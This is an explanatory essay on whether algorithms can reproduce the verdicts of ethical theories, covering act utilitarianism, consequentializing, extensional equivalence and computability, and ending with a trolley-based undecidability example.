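# Can a computable procedure give the same verdicts as an ethical theory?

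## The claim, and the difference between a moral standard and a method of deciding

An ethical theory is a general account of which acts morality requires, permits or forbids, and why. In utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on its effects on well-being; in Kantian ethics, it depends on whether the principle behind the act could hold for everyone. Applied to a particular case, a theory gives a verdict of required, permitted or forbidden on each act open to the agent. Now that machines make decisions that affect people, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a machine could work out these verdicts.

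In *Ethics in Computing*, an undergraduate thesis in mathematics and philosophy, David Hale (2019) argued that some computable decision procedures are "sufficiently extensionally equivalent to ethical theories for practical usage". A decision procedure is a method that an agent follows to choose an act. Two sets of verdicts are extensionally equivalent when they agree in every case, whatever the reasons behind them. According to his abstract, exact equivalence is impossible, but computable procedures can in theory agree to a large extent with utilitarianism and with Kantian ethics. The abstract also lists common weaknesses of such algorithms, including expected values that do not exist and the obstacles that Arrow's impossibility theorem creates for comparing alternatives.

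A bachelor's thesis settles little by itself, but the sentence is useful because it specifies exactly what a machine would have to achieve, and a reader can test each of its terms separately.

Before Hale, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, two founders of machine ethics, called on researchers to make ethics computable, arguing that this would force theorists to spell out how an agent ought to act in a dilemma. A volume they edited includes Blay Whitby's *On Computable Morality* (2011), about machines as moral advisors. Whitby observes that machines already give moral advice and even make moral decisions, and separates whether people can build such advisors from whether they should. Hale's claim concerns only what is possible.

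Some writers reject even that much. *Computing Ethics for the Ethics of Computing*, which borrows ideas from programming to teach students moral theories, warns that "no mechanical procedure exists for making ethical decisions". In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) raises the milder worry that moral reasoning lacks a precise mathematical framework, unlike fields such as logic and reasoning under uncertainty. Whether either doubt applies to Hale depends on what a theory determines and what a machine can follow.

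### What a theory fixes

Act utilitarianism is the easiest theory to write down. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have led to more overall well-being. Suppose a doctor gives a lethal injection to a patient with a terminal and painful disease, at the patient's sincere request. Even if the law forbids the injection and colleagues condemn it, an act utilitarian considers it right if no other act open to the doctor would have produced more well-being, and wrong otherwise.

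Eggleston states the theory in a nearly mathematical form. Suppose an agent can perform any of seven acts, A₁ to A₇, and let W(Aᵢ) be the world that would result from act Aᵢ. The seven worlds are ranked by total well-being. If one world has the most, the act that leads to it is required and the other six are forbidden. If several worlds tie for the most, any act that leads to one of them is permitted, the rest are forbidden, and the agent must pick one of the permitted acts. The theory thus works like a function that takes a case as input and returns verdicts. The complete set of those verdicts is the theory's extension.

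The definition supplies a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right according to the theory, whether or not anyone can apply it. It doesn't require that anyone be able to find the ranking. Overall well-being includes the well-being of every creature that has any, in every place and at every time. Plato's dialogues still please some students and bore others, and so, as Eggleston remarks, the exact moral value of acts more than two thousand years old is still changing.

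### What a machine can follow

The word "computable" got its exact meaning in the 1930s, from work on what a person can calculate by rote. An algorithm is what logicians call an effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four conditions that such a method must meet. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. If they are followed without error, they give the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry them out with only pencil and paper, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so.

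One example is the truth table, which tests whether a formula of elementary logic is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. Anyone can fill one in mechanically, but a formula with n variables requires 2ⁿ rows, so thirty variables require more than a billion. The method is still an algorithm, because the definition sets no limit on time or paper.

Alan Turing replaced the informal notion of an effective method with a precise one in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a finite stock of symbols and a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and that symbol and the current state determine what it writes, where it moves and which state comes next. Turing modelled it on the clerks, then called computers, who did calculations for a living. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and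 the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method.

Because "effective" is an informal word, logicians have conventionally treated the thesis as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a theorem. Every effectively calculable function anyone has examined has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Church, Turing and several others also proposed very different definitions, which all turned out to describe the same functions. Kurt Gödel had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and was convinced only after he saw Turing's.

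The Church-Turing thesis makes the vague question about ethics definite. A moral procedure is computable if a clerk with no moral insight, but with unlimited time and paper, could get from a written description of any case to the procedure's verdict. Someone who believes that good judgement needs fresh insight in each new case will expect the clerk to fail, and the thesis gives no reason to think otherwise, because it identifies what rote methods can do without implying that every question has one. Turing proved that there are real numbers no Turing machine can compute. Such numbers must exist because there are no more programs than whole numbers, but far more real numbers than whole numbers.

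### Bales and the charge of impracticality

Critics of act utilitarianism complained that nobody could follow it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such complaints confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales 1973), a Polish version of the article, describes the complaints in some detail.

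The mildest is that comparing consequences takes time. A bystander who sits down to compare the consequences of the various ways of helping or not helping a drowning man has in effect chosen not to help. Trivial acts make the comparison even longer, because one could always take one step to the left, or two, or a step back, and an agent who had to assess all of these would never act.

A harsher version of the objection is that comparing consequences leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B, and compares their consequences before choosing. Comparing is also an act, C, which the agent could perform or skip, so the agent has to compare A, B and C. That comparison is another act, D, and so on without end. Defenders such as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart answered that a utilitarian can rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises out of habit. The critics replied that the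 agent must still decide each time whether the rule applies. In Turing's terms, a method that regresses like this is not an algorithm, because it never finishes.

Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, described a Frenchman living in wartime England who has to decide whether to obey a government request to heat his room to no more than 50°F. He reasons that nearly everyone else will comply, so using a little extra gas will not harm the war effort, and he will be much more comfortable at 70°F. If the whole country reasoned the same way, it would lose the war.

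Bales replied that these arguments count, at most, against one way of deciding, which is to estimate and compare the probable consequences of each alternative. They don't count against the criterion itself. It could be true both that acts are right exactly when they produce the most good and that trying to work out which acts those are is a hopeless way to live. Bales gives an extreme example, the statement that acts are right if and only if they have the property of rightness. This is true and picks out all and only the right acts, but it would not help the Frenchman at all. Similarly, a person in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether a jump would be fatal would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in coping with the world.

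Bales did not try to show that act utilitarianism is true, and conceded that if it makes keeping the room warm right, Brandt has found a serious gap in the criterion itself. Bales also pointed out that we cannot judge how well a decision procedure works without already having an account of which acts are right. This matters for Hale's claim as much as for utilitarians, because nobody can measure how closely a machine's output agrees with a theory unless the theory supplies verdicts independently of the machine.

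Frazier (1994), in *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures*, judged the reply effective, "even if somewhat unappealing". It may be unappealing because the bystander at the water's edge wanted to know what to do, and Bales supplies a standard that someone could later use to assess the choice. Cekić (2018), in *Utilitarizam*, objects on historical grounds that, although the separation of standard from method is increasingly accepted, utilitarianism on the standard reading prescribes both an aim and a way of acting, and passages in Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill support that reading. Bales had anticipated this objection and answered that present-day utilitarians need not inherit the mistakes of earlier ones.

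Chappell's *Option Ranges* makes a more radical objection to act utilitarianism. It argues that any agent at any moment has indefinitely many options, so no one can ever tell which is best, and that this disqualifies the theory as a criterion as well as a method of deciding. The conclusion does not follow if a criterion can hold without anyone being able to apply it. But the premise is still a problem for testing a machine against act utilitarianism, because the tester would need to know the right answers. The tester could give the machine a short, fixed list of acts and compare verdicts only on those, but agreement would then prove less.

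### A theory that forbids its own use

Bales showed that act utilitarians need not decide by calculation. Many of them now go further and think that people generally ought not to. Eggleston reports that critics expect decisions to become cripplingly slow if people drop common-sense morality and try to maximise well-being in every decision. Critics also expect people to resolve doubts about consequences in their own favour. Plans would collapse because everyone would treat each moment as a fresh chance to do better, and promises and friendships would suffer too. People would end up with less well-being, so deciding this way would be wrong by the utilitarian standard itself. Philosophers call a theory self-defeating when this happens.

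The usual answer builds on Bales. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, sets out a reply that consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, does not require constant calculation. It recommends deciding in whatever way will in fact lead to the best outcome. Eggleston suggests that for most people that way is probably some variant of common-sense morality, in which they value honesty and loyalty for their own sake. This commitment is deeper than following a rule of thumb. A shopper who wants the tastiest tomato goes by colour and firmness but drops that guideline as soon as a better sign turns up, whereas people with the recommended outlook would feel guilty about breaking a promise even when convinced that breaking it would do the most good.

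In a case from W. D. Ross, which Eggleston quotes, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while some other act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. The criterion requires the agent to break the promise, but an agent with the recommended outlook keeps it. The utilitarian who recommends this procedure knows that its verdicts will differ from the criterion's in such cases. We can therefore rate a procedure by how often its verdicts match the theory's or by how much good comes of adopting it. Hale's claim concerns the match between verdicts, and the procedure that matches best may not be the one that does the most good.

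Rule utilitarians use the same rules as both the moral standard and the method of deciding. They count an act as right if it is permitted by the system of rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. Act utilitarians who separate the standard from the method face a different objection. Critics say that if almost no one should decide by the theory, it can hardly serve as the morality that a society publicly affirms.

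### Agents who are mistaken or unsure

Someone who fully accepts a moral theory may still lack the facts to apply it. *Making Morality Work* (Smith 2018) describes a soldier who knows he must not kill innocent civilians, but cannot tell whether the driver of an old car careening towards him is a civilian or a terrorist with a bomb. The case raises the question of whether we should reject a moral code that such a person cannot use.

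Whether an agent can use a moral principle depends on what "use" means. Smith distinguishes two senses in *Making Morality Work*, as Graham (2019) explains in a review of the book. An agent can use a principle in the core sense if her beliefs about her options would lead her to derive a prescription from it when she wants its guidance. She can use it in the extended sense only if those beliefs are also true. A soldier who is fully but wrongly convinced that the driver is a bomber can use his principle only in the core sense. The soldier who cannot tell whether the driver is a bomber cannot use it in either sense.

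The distinction between a moral standard and a method of deciding applies to machines almost unchanged. A program receives a finite description of the case, its encoding, and may derive exactly what the theory implies for that description. If the description is false, the verdict can still be wrong for the actual case. A claim that a machine agrees with a theory therefore needs to specify whether they agree about the case as described or the case as it is.

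When agents err about the facts, Smith accepts what she calls the austere response, that the fault lies with the agents and the theory needs no change. When they are ignorant or uncertain, she keeps the theory as the criterion and adds a ranked series of decision guides. The top guide is identical to the criterion. The next is to maximise expected deontic value, roughly the moral value of an act averaged over the ways things might turn out, weighted by their probability. The bottom guide permits everything. Agents follow the highest guide they can use.

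This closely resembles a program that loops through a list until a test succeeds. But an agent may also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith adds precepts for ranking the guides, maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on without limit, and the agent gets her guidance at the first level where she is certain. Smith grants that an agent who is uncertain at every level gets no guidance, but expects such agents to be uncommon. Graham is less optimistic, and suspects that people become less certain as the questions become more abstract. A machine's designers can fix the ranking in advance, which ends the search, but they may rank the guides wrongly.

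Graham also thinks that Smith asks too much in requiring full belief. Suppose pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing, and otherwise changes nothing. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism can see that they should press it, without being certain of anything further. The example is convincing but easy, since pressing can never turn out worse than not pressing. In contrast to Smith's optimism, Clarke-Doane (2021) argues in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* that no moral theory is usable by every agent, even among agents who know all the normative facts.

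### Different agents, different procedures

If the right decision procedure is the one that works best for a given agent, it should vary with what the agent can do. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short paper from a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, concludes from this that certain kinds of artificial agent should use different procedures from humans. The paper applies the idea to the design of ethical AI and to the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it.

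Two of the reasons against direct calculation by humans are weaker for machines, which gives the argument some force. Computers do not find calculation tedious, and a program does not favour its own comfort unless someone builds in that bias. The worry about coordination remains, because people still need to know in advance that the machine will stick to a plan. Greater speed also does not remove ignorance of the distant future. Hitler's ancestors could not have foreseen what would follow from having children, and a faster calculator in their position would have had no more information.

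The paper's conclusion also implies that even if common-sense morality is the best procedure for humans, engineers should not necessarily copy it into a machine. Part of the argument for it depends on human weaknesses that the machine may lack.

### The parts of the claim

Hale's sentence combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is the assumption that an ethical theory determines verdicts. Act utilitarianism does so only once its defenders have settled some open questions. Eggleston mentions three: what well-being is, whether an act's actual or its reasonably expected effects count, and whether to maximise the total or the average. Each combination of answers gives a different function from cases to verdicts, and a machine that matches one may not match another.

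The claim is then that some procedure matches those verdicts closely enough. "Sufficiently" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much mismatch is allowed and which cases to compare.

Hale needs the same procedure to be computable as well. A program that permits every act is computable but matches no serious ethical theory, while an all-knowing adviser might match a theory perfectly without following any algorithm. The theory itself need not be computable, so the thesis can deny exact equivalence and still assert that computable procedures come close.

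Finally, the phrase "for practical usage" presupposes that practical use requires agreement in verdicts. One reason to doubt this is that the agent who keeps the promise to A departs from the act-utilitarian verdict but may still be following the best method an act utilitarian could recommend to her.

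## When two theories give the same verdicts

Logicians distinguish the extension of a term, which is the set of things it applies to, from its intension, which is the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" have the same extension, because any flat triangle that meets one condition also meets the other. Their intensions differ, since one concerns lengths and the other angles, and someone could understand both phrases without knowing that they pick out the same triangles. (Many logicians use "intension" more narrowly, for the way a term's extension varies across possible worlds. In that sense the two phrases share an intension as well.)

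Ethical theories can be related in the same way. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares ordinary utilitarianism with a religious version. In the religious version, acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God, being perfectly good, wills that everyone maximize pleasure net of pain. Both theories require the same acts. But a believer who became convinced that God wills cruelty would have to accept that cruelty is right, whereas a utilitarian's verdicts do not depend on what God wills.

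In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) calls a theory's extension its "deontic output", and calls two theories deontically equivalent if and only if they have the same output. Brown models a choice as an agent i and a finite set A of possible worlds, one for each act open to the agent. Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds in A that the theory permits the agent to bring about.

Much of the literature on equivalence concerns consequentialism. James Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore defends nearly the same claim, which he calls the Deontic Equivalence Thesis. Both theses cover only plausible theories, so their defenders can set aside a counterexample as implausible.

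### Which cases, and which verdicts

Whether two moral theories are equivalent depends on the set of acts considered. Similarly, a triangle with equal sides always has equal angles, and vice versa, but a rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles. Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, points out that deontic equivalence requires agreement about all possible acts, not just every act anyone has ever performed.

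That standard suits philosophers, who test theories on invented cases. An engineer may care only about likely cases, or about the cases that one machine will handle. A program that allocates hospital beds never has to decide whether to lie to a murderer. Equivalence is easier over a small domain, but it guarantees less, because two procedures that give the same verdicts on all of this year's cases may differ when the hospital opens a new ward.

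The choice of domain can even settle a philosophical dispute. Brown counts every pairing of an agent with a set of worlds as a choice, including choices nobody could face, such as whether ever to have existed. If only realistic choices counted, perhaps no two people would ever choose between the same worlds, so a theory that sets different aims for different people would never give two of them different verdicts on the same choice. Brown acknowledges that this would remove one of the obstacles described below.

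A claim that two theories give the same verdicts must also specify how finely it distinguishes verdicts. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Two theories might both permit you to take the aspirin or give it away, while only one counts giving it away as supererogatory, which means good beyond what duty requires. These theories agree about which acts are permitted but disagree about which are supererogatory. Similarly, a program that always returns at least one permitted act cannot match a theory that contains moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong.

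### One ambulance and a promise

A dispatcher has promised the only ambulance to a patient, whose chance of survival it would raise by 0.9. Before it leaves, three other people call. The ambulance could help all three instead, raising each one's chance by 0.4, for a total of 1.2 expected lives against 0.9 for the patient. A utilitarian who counts only expected lives would break the promise, while a dispatcher with a duty to keep promises would send the ambulance to the patient.

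Now suppose that breaking a promise lowers an act's score by c expected lives. Breaking this promise then scores 1.2 − c and keeping it scores 0.9, so keeping it has the higher score whenever c is greater than 0.3. At exactly 0.3 the two acts tie and both are permitted, which does not match a duty that forbids one of them. If c is 0.5, the dispatcher who calculates and the dispatcher who acts on duty do the same thing.

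This one case does not determine the penalty c for breaking the promise, because 31 works as well as 0.31. Cases with more callers would distinguish between these values. With n callers in need, breaking the promise scores 0.4n − c, which is higher than 0.9 when n is greater than (0.9 + c)/0.4. That takes 4 callers if c is 0.5, 28 if c is 10, and 2,503 if c is 1,000.

A finite penalty for breaking a promise may therefore fit a duty that enough lives can outweigh, which is how W. D. Ross understood the duty to keep promises. No finite penalty matches an absolute duty in every case if the number of callers has no limit and the calculation simply adds up their gains, because the total will eventually exceed any penalty we choose. A finite penalty can match an absolute duty if the number of callers is limited. In a district of 50,000 people, diverting an ambulance can never save more than 50,000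 expected lives, so a penalty equal to 50,000 lives protects the promise in every case that could arise there.

Assigning infinite disvalue to breaking a promise can repair the unlimited case only if at least one option breaks no promise. Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes an absolute ban on lying recast in this way, with each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. Suppose the dispatcher has carelessly promised the same ambulance to two people. Each option now breaks a promise and scores minus infinity, however many lives it saves, so the calculation ranks neither above the other.

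Strict priority avoids the problem. We give each act two scores, the number of promises it breaks and the expected number of lives it saves, and compare lives only when the acts break the same number of promises. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter and then by second. Keeping the original promise breaks none and diverting the ambulance breaks one, so keeping the promise ranks higher for any number of callers. If the dispatcher has made two incompatible promises, each option breaks one, and expected lives decide. A strict absolutist might still object that this case is a dilemma in which both acts are wrong.

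### Turning duties into consequences

The calculation with a penalty for promise-breaking is an example of consequentializing, which means constructing a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as a non-consequentialist one. In 1993, Dreier described how to do this by including in an act's consequences whatever features of the act are relevant under the original theory.

This requires a broad notion of a consequence. Consequentializers include in an act's outcome everything that would be the case if the agent performed it, including the fact that she performed it. A broken promise therefore counts as a consequence of breaking it, even though it does not seem to be an effect in the way that a patient's death might be. Dreier calls this a constitutive consequence, as opposed to a causal one. Consequentializers then weigh these consequences so that the permitted acts rank highest,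 as the penalty and the strict priority did for the dispatcher.

Weights alone are not enough, because many duties are personal. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. By common sense, Abe should keep his promise. But if every broken promise counts as a loss of c, keeping it leads to a loss of 2c and breaking it to a loss of c. We could get the right verdict for Abe by counting his promise as 3c. But if Bert were in Abe's position, he would then have to break his own promise to protect Abe's. Getting both cases right would require ranking Abe's promise above Bert's and Bert's above Abe's, which no single ranking can do.

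Consequentializers respond by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise is better relative to Abe, and the outcome in which Bert keeps his is better relative to Bert. As Baumann notes, an outcome can be better relative to Abe without being better for him, since he may gain nothing from keeping his word. The rankings must also vary with time, because many theories forbid an agent to break one promise today even to avoid breaking several next week.

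Optional sacrifices need a further device. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your moderate pain, because you have built up a tolerance. Two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away does twice as much good, but common sense permits you to keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that reaches this verdict with two rankings, one by the benefit to others and one by the total benefit, with your own share multiplied by ten. An act is permitted unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Giving the tablets away ranks higher on the benefit to others (2 to 0), and keeping them ranks higher on the weighted total (10 to 2), so both are permitted. The entry concedes that the multiplier of ten is arbitrary.

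One shortcut is what Portmore calls the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. It ranks the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that the theory forbids. If such a ranking exists, a new theory based on it gives the same verdicts as the original. But building the ranking requires already knowing those verdicts, and the match doesn't show that the new theory is easier to compute than the old one.

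How exact the match must be depends on what the new theory is for. Some philosophers hope to find a version of consequentialism they can believe, and they will accept a few mismatches if the ranking becomes more credible. Others, such as Seth Lazar, want to apply decision theory to duties when the facts are uncertain, and they need the verdicts to match exactly so that the ranking still represents the original theory. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that the strategy undercuts whatever made consequentialism compelling. That is a reason to doubt the resulting theory, but its verdicts could still match those of the original.

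### Brown's three exceptions

Brown argues that the recipe fails for some familiar theories. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the permitted acts are all and only those with the best outcomes. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of worlds. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

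- **Agent neutrality:** Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so any two agents choosing between the same worlds get the same verdicts.
- **No moral dilemmas:** Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so at least one act is always permitted.
- **Dominance:** if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one choice, then y is forbidden in every choice where the same agent could have x.

Theories with personal duties violate agent neutrality. If each of us must avoid violating rights personally, and you violate someone's rights in one world while I do so in another, we have to choose differently between the same two worlds. Giving each person a separate ranking would match the theory's verdicts, but Brown objects that too many sets of rankings would then be suitable. No verdict depends on whether one outcome is better relative to you than another is relative to me, so we could settle such comparisons however we liked. Brown concludes that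 these theories contain no single "good" for everyone to maximise. This is a reason not to call them consequentialist, but it doesn't prevent us from matching their verdicts, because any of the suitable sets will do.

A theory with absolute prohibitions can violate the condition on dilemmas, because it permits nothing when every available act would infringe some absolute right. A complete ranking of finitely many outcomes, by contrast, always has at least one highest-ranked outcome.

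The dominance condition rules out theories on which a good enough result suffices. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. When the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the threshold is 96, so the act that produces 100 is right and the act that produces 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the threshold falls to 80 and both acts are right. No single ranking can put 100 above 80, as the first choice requires, and also rank them equally, as the second requires. But applying the rule takes only simple arithmetic, so a theory that can't be consequentialized can still pose no problem for Hale, whose procedure need not rank outcomes on one scale.

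Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism permits an act if no alternative is better both overall and for everyone except the agent. Portmore presents it as a version of act-consequentialism, but Brown lists a closely related formulation among the theories that violate dominance.

### Hurley on acting rightly

Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that the recipe fails for mainstream theories too, because Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics judge more than the type of act. In an example from Derek Parfit, a gangster pays for his coffee, but not out of respect for the barista, while a decent customer pays because it is fair. Both perform the right type of act, but an Aristotelian would say that only the decent customer acts justly. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper who deals honestly out of self-interest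 acts in accordance with duty but not from duty.

Hurley considers two ways of building a consequentialist counterpart to Aristotle's or Kant's theory. If the counterpart ranks outcomes only by whether people pay, it doesn't give the verdict that the gangster fails to act justly. If it also ranks outcomes by the agent's reasons, it does give that verdict, but the best outcome is now that someone does the right thing for the reasons Aristotle or Kant approved. Hurley thinks this only restates the original theory and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

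An opponent could reply that judgements about reasons assess the person and not the act. Hurley suggests in response that "acted justly" assesses an act in the way that "knowledge" assesses a belief. A belief can be true by luck, but we don't call it knowledge unless the believer holds it for good reasons, and this is an assessment of the belief itself. The comparison is reasonable, but Hurley also grants, at least for the sake of argument, that both theories have verdicts that ignore the agent's reasons. A counterpart could still match those verdicts. Hurley's objection therefore matters most to someone who wants a machine to match everything a Kantian would judge about an act, and less to someone who only wants it to act as a Kantian would, such as by paying for the coffee. This leaves open whether the reasons should matter even when the acts match.

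### Dilemmas and made-to-order assumptions

David promised to call his wife at exactly 5 pm, then forgot and promised to call a friend at the same time. If this is a prohibition dilemma, nothing he can do is permitted. If it is an obligation dilemma, he is required to make both calls, even though he can't. Dreier called theories with prohibition dilemmas implausible, which puts them outside his thesis. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen (2020) instead tries five ways of matching their verdicts.

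One option is to say that the values at stake are incomparable, and to forbid any act that isn't at least as good as every alternative. Suppose that keeping promises and sparing people pain are incomparable. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, but a demon will inflict twenty years of agony on her if you go. Then you also face a dilemma, because both going and staying away are forbidden. But hardly anyone would think it wrong to stay away. Brown objects more generally that if no alternative is better than an act, the act is among the best, and a consequentialist must permit it.

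Another way is to forbid every act whose outcome falls below a fixed level of value. Suppose you have been tricked into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you hold on, five billion people will die. Any level high enough to forbid breaking arms in ordinary cases is above the value of both outcomes, so the theory forbids both letting go and holding on, although you should obviously let go.

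A theory could also permit only acts that rank first in several rankings at once, such as one for each person affected. But buying one brand of soap is better for its maker and worse for its competitor, so ordinary shopping would become a dilemma with no permitted option.

Portmore suggested that the ranking might depend on what the agent actually does. Suppose that only the preferences of actual people count, and a couple want a child who would strongly prefer not to exist. If they have the child, its preferences count, so they should have refrained. If they refrain, only their own preferences count, so they should have had the child. This produces a genuine dilemma, but it doesn't help with David's case, because his choice of whom to call changes neither who exists nor what anyone prefers.

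The last device adds impossible acts to the list of options. Each call David could make is then worse than the impossible act of making both calls at once. But in almost every situation, some impossible act would be better than all the possible ones.

Suikkanen accepts that we can adjust each of these devices until it classifies as dilemmas exactly the cases that common sense does, so Dreier's thesis survives. But the only support for the adjustments is the verdicts they were meant to produce. This is also a practical problem for a machine, because whenever a new kind of case came up, someone who already knew the right verdict would have to check the adjustment.

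### Rival explanations of the same verdicts

A non-consequentialist theory can also be designed to give the same verdicts as a consequentialist one. Benjamin Sachs suggested turning a consequentialist theory's verdicts into a list of commandments, with one "do" or "don't" for each. Shelly Kagan had dismissed a similar list as a shopping list. Baumann proposes grouping the entries under general duties where possible and then adding a non-consequentialist explanation. For example, a Kantian could maintain that we treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximising total utility. This would be a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts, though Baumann admits that such theories may be much less systematic than traditional ones.

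Philosophers disagree about what these methods, if they work, would mean for the dispute between the traditions. Jennie Louise concluded that we are all consequentialists now. Brown warned that a consequentialism able to absorb every theory would be empty. Brown also argued that having a consequentialist counterpart doesn't make a theory consequentialist, just as having a blue replica doesn't make a red house blue. Dreier sees a theory and its counterpart as one view in different notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. He doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome that is independent of what we should choose, and infers that only a theory's verdicts matter.

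Baumann argues instead that rival theories may share all their verdicts and still be rivals. Suppose an act treats people as ends in themselves if and only if it has the best outcome. A Kantian will say that an act that does both is right because it respects people, and a consequentialist will say that it is right because of its outcome. The two features always occur together, but that doesn't settle which of them makes the act right. Baumann compares this with science, where two theories can fit all possible observations and still explain them differently.

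Baumann's conclusion is conditional, since it is not yet clear that the methods can handle every theory. Dreier's alternative is hard to refute, but it depends on the claim that only verdicts matter in a moral view, which most philosophers find even less plausible than the equivalence thesis it is meant to support. If Baumann is right, even a complete and faultless record of a machine's verdicts would not show whether its designers had given it Kantian duties or a consequentialist ranking built to match them.

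## Which verdicts an algorithm can compute

A machine's encoding of a case, such as a form with boxes ticked or a page of text, is a finite string of symbols. Let x encode a case and one act open to the agent, and let V(x) be the theory's verdict on that act. V is computable if some algorithm, given any x in the domain, stops after finitely many steps and outputs V(x).

The definition doesn't require anyone to know which algorithm is correct. Suppose a theory permits people to eat oysters if and only if oysters feel no pain, and nobody knows whether they do. One program answers "permitted" when asked about eating oysters, and another answers "forbidden". One of the two gives the theory's verdict, so the verdict is computable.

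Recasting a theory in another form cannot make its verdicts computable if they weren't already. Suppose a Kantian theory and its consequentialist counterpart agree about every encoded case. Both theories then define the same function from cases to verdicts, so any algorithm that computes one theory's verdicts also computes the other's. Recasting might still help someone find an algorithm that already exists. If the two theories describe cases differently, one by duties and the other by outcomes, the result holds as long as an algorithm can translate each description into the other.

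A computable procedure can approximate an ethical theory that no algorithm computes, but it must give a wrong answer, or none, in infinitely many cases. If it failed in only finitely many, a programmer could add the correct answers as a list of exceptions, and the resulting program would compute the theory exactly.

### Finite domains

Suppose a hospital describes every case on a form with 30 yes-or-no questions. There are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) ways to fill it in. A program can store a verdict for each one and look it up when a form arrives. At two bits per verdict, the table takes about 268 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone.

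Such a table exists for any theory that gives a verdict on every form. The rows don't have to follow a pattern, so even a theory that rejects general rules has one. Hale's claim is therefore trivially true over a finite domain, where a procedure can match the theory's verdicts exactly.

The difficulty is knowing the entries. Stenseke (2023) illustrates the numbers with a salad bar in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 different salads, and finding the best by imagining the taste of one every second would take about 34 years. An ethicist filling in one row of the hospital's table per second would need just as long, or about 37 billion years if the form had 60 questions. A general rule could fill in the rows faster, but only someone who already knew that the rule matched the theory could trust the result.

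The form can also leave out something that matters. If promises affect the theory's verdicts but the form has no question about whether the hospital has promised the bed to someone, two cases with different verdicts can share a row. Any verdict in that row will be wrong for one of them.

### Why most verdict functions have no algorithm

Any real machine will face only finitely many cases, but its designers usually can't list them in advance. A more natural domain is the set of all descriptions, of any length. This set is infinite, so no finite table covers it.

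A counting argument shows that most verdict functions on this domain have no algorithm. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all programs by length, and alphabetically within each length, as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We can list the cases in the same way, as c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on. Define a verdict function that forbids the act in case cₙ if program Pₙ permits it, and permits the act otherwise. This function differs from each program Pₙ on case cₙ, so no program computes it. The same reasoning shows that verdict functions are too numerous to list, so the computable ones are a vanishingly small share.

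This tells us little about ethics, however, because nobody believes in a morality that consists of contradicting a list of programs. Any theory that a person can write down is also a finite string of symbols, so there are no more such theories than there are programs. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out that all of them are computable. To show that some are not, we need a recognisable moral problem that no algorithm solves.

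### The engineer in custody

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed a case from the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley towards fewer people. They first describe cases in which a human and a robot are equally helpless. In one, there is no right choice because both tracks have people on them. In another, you shoot a villain to stop her from throwing a switch because you don't know that the switch has rusted and will not move.

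Their last case rules out these excuses. Workers are repairing the switch, and the villain of the earlier cases, an engineer who says she has repented, has designed an automatic controller for it. Her software might be sound, or it might direct a trolley at the workers on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. She brings the controller in person and hands over the complete source code. A robot holds her in custody while it checks the code. It must release her if the software is safe on every input and keep her in custody otherwise. The code alone determines which choice is right, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and the robot has unlimited time. Yet no algorithm can make the right choice for every program the engineer might have written.

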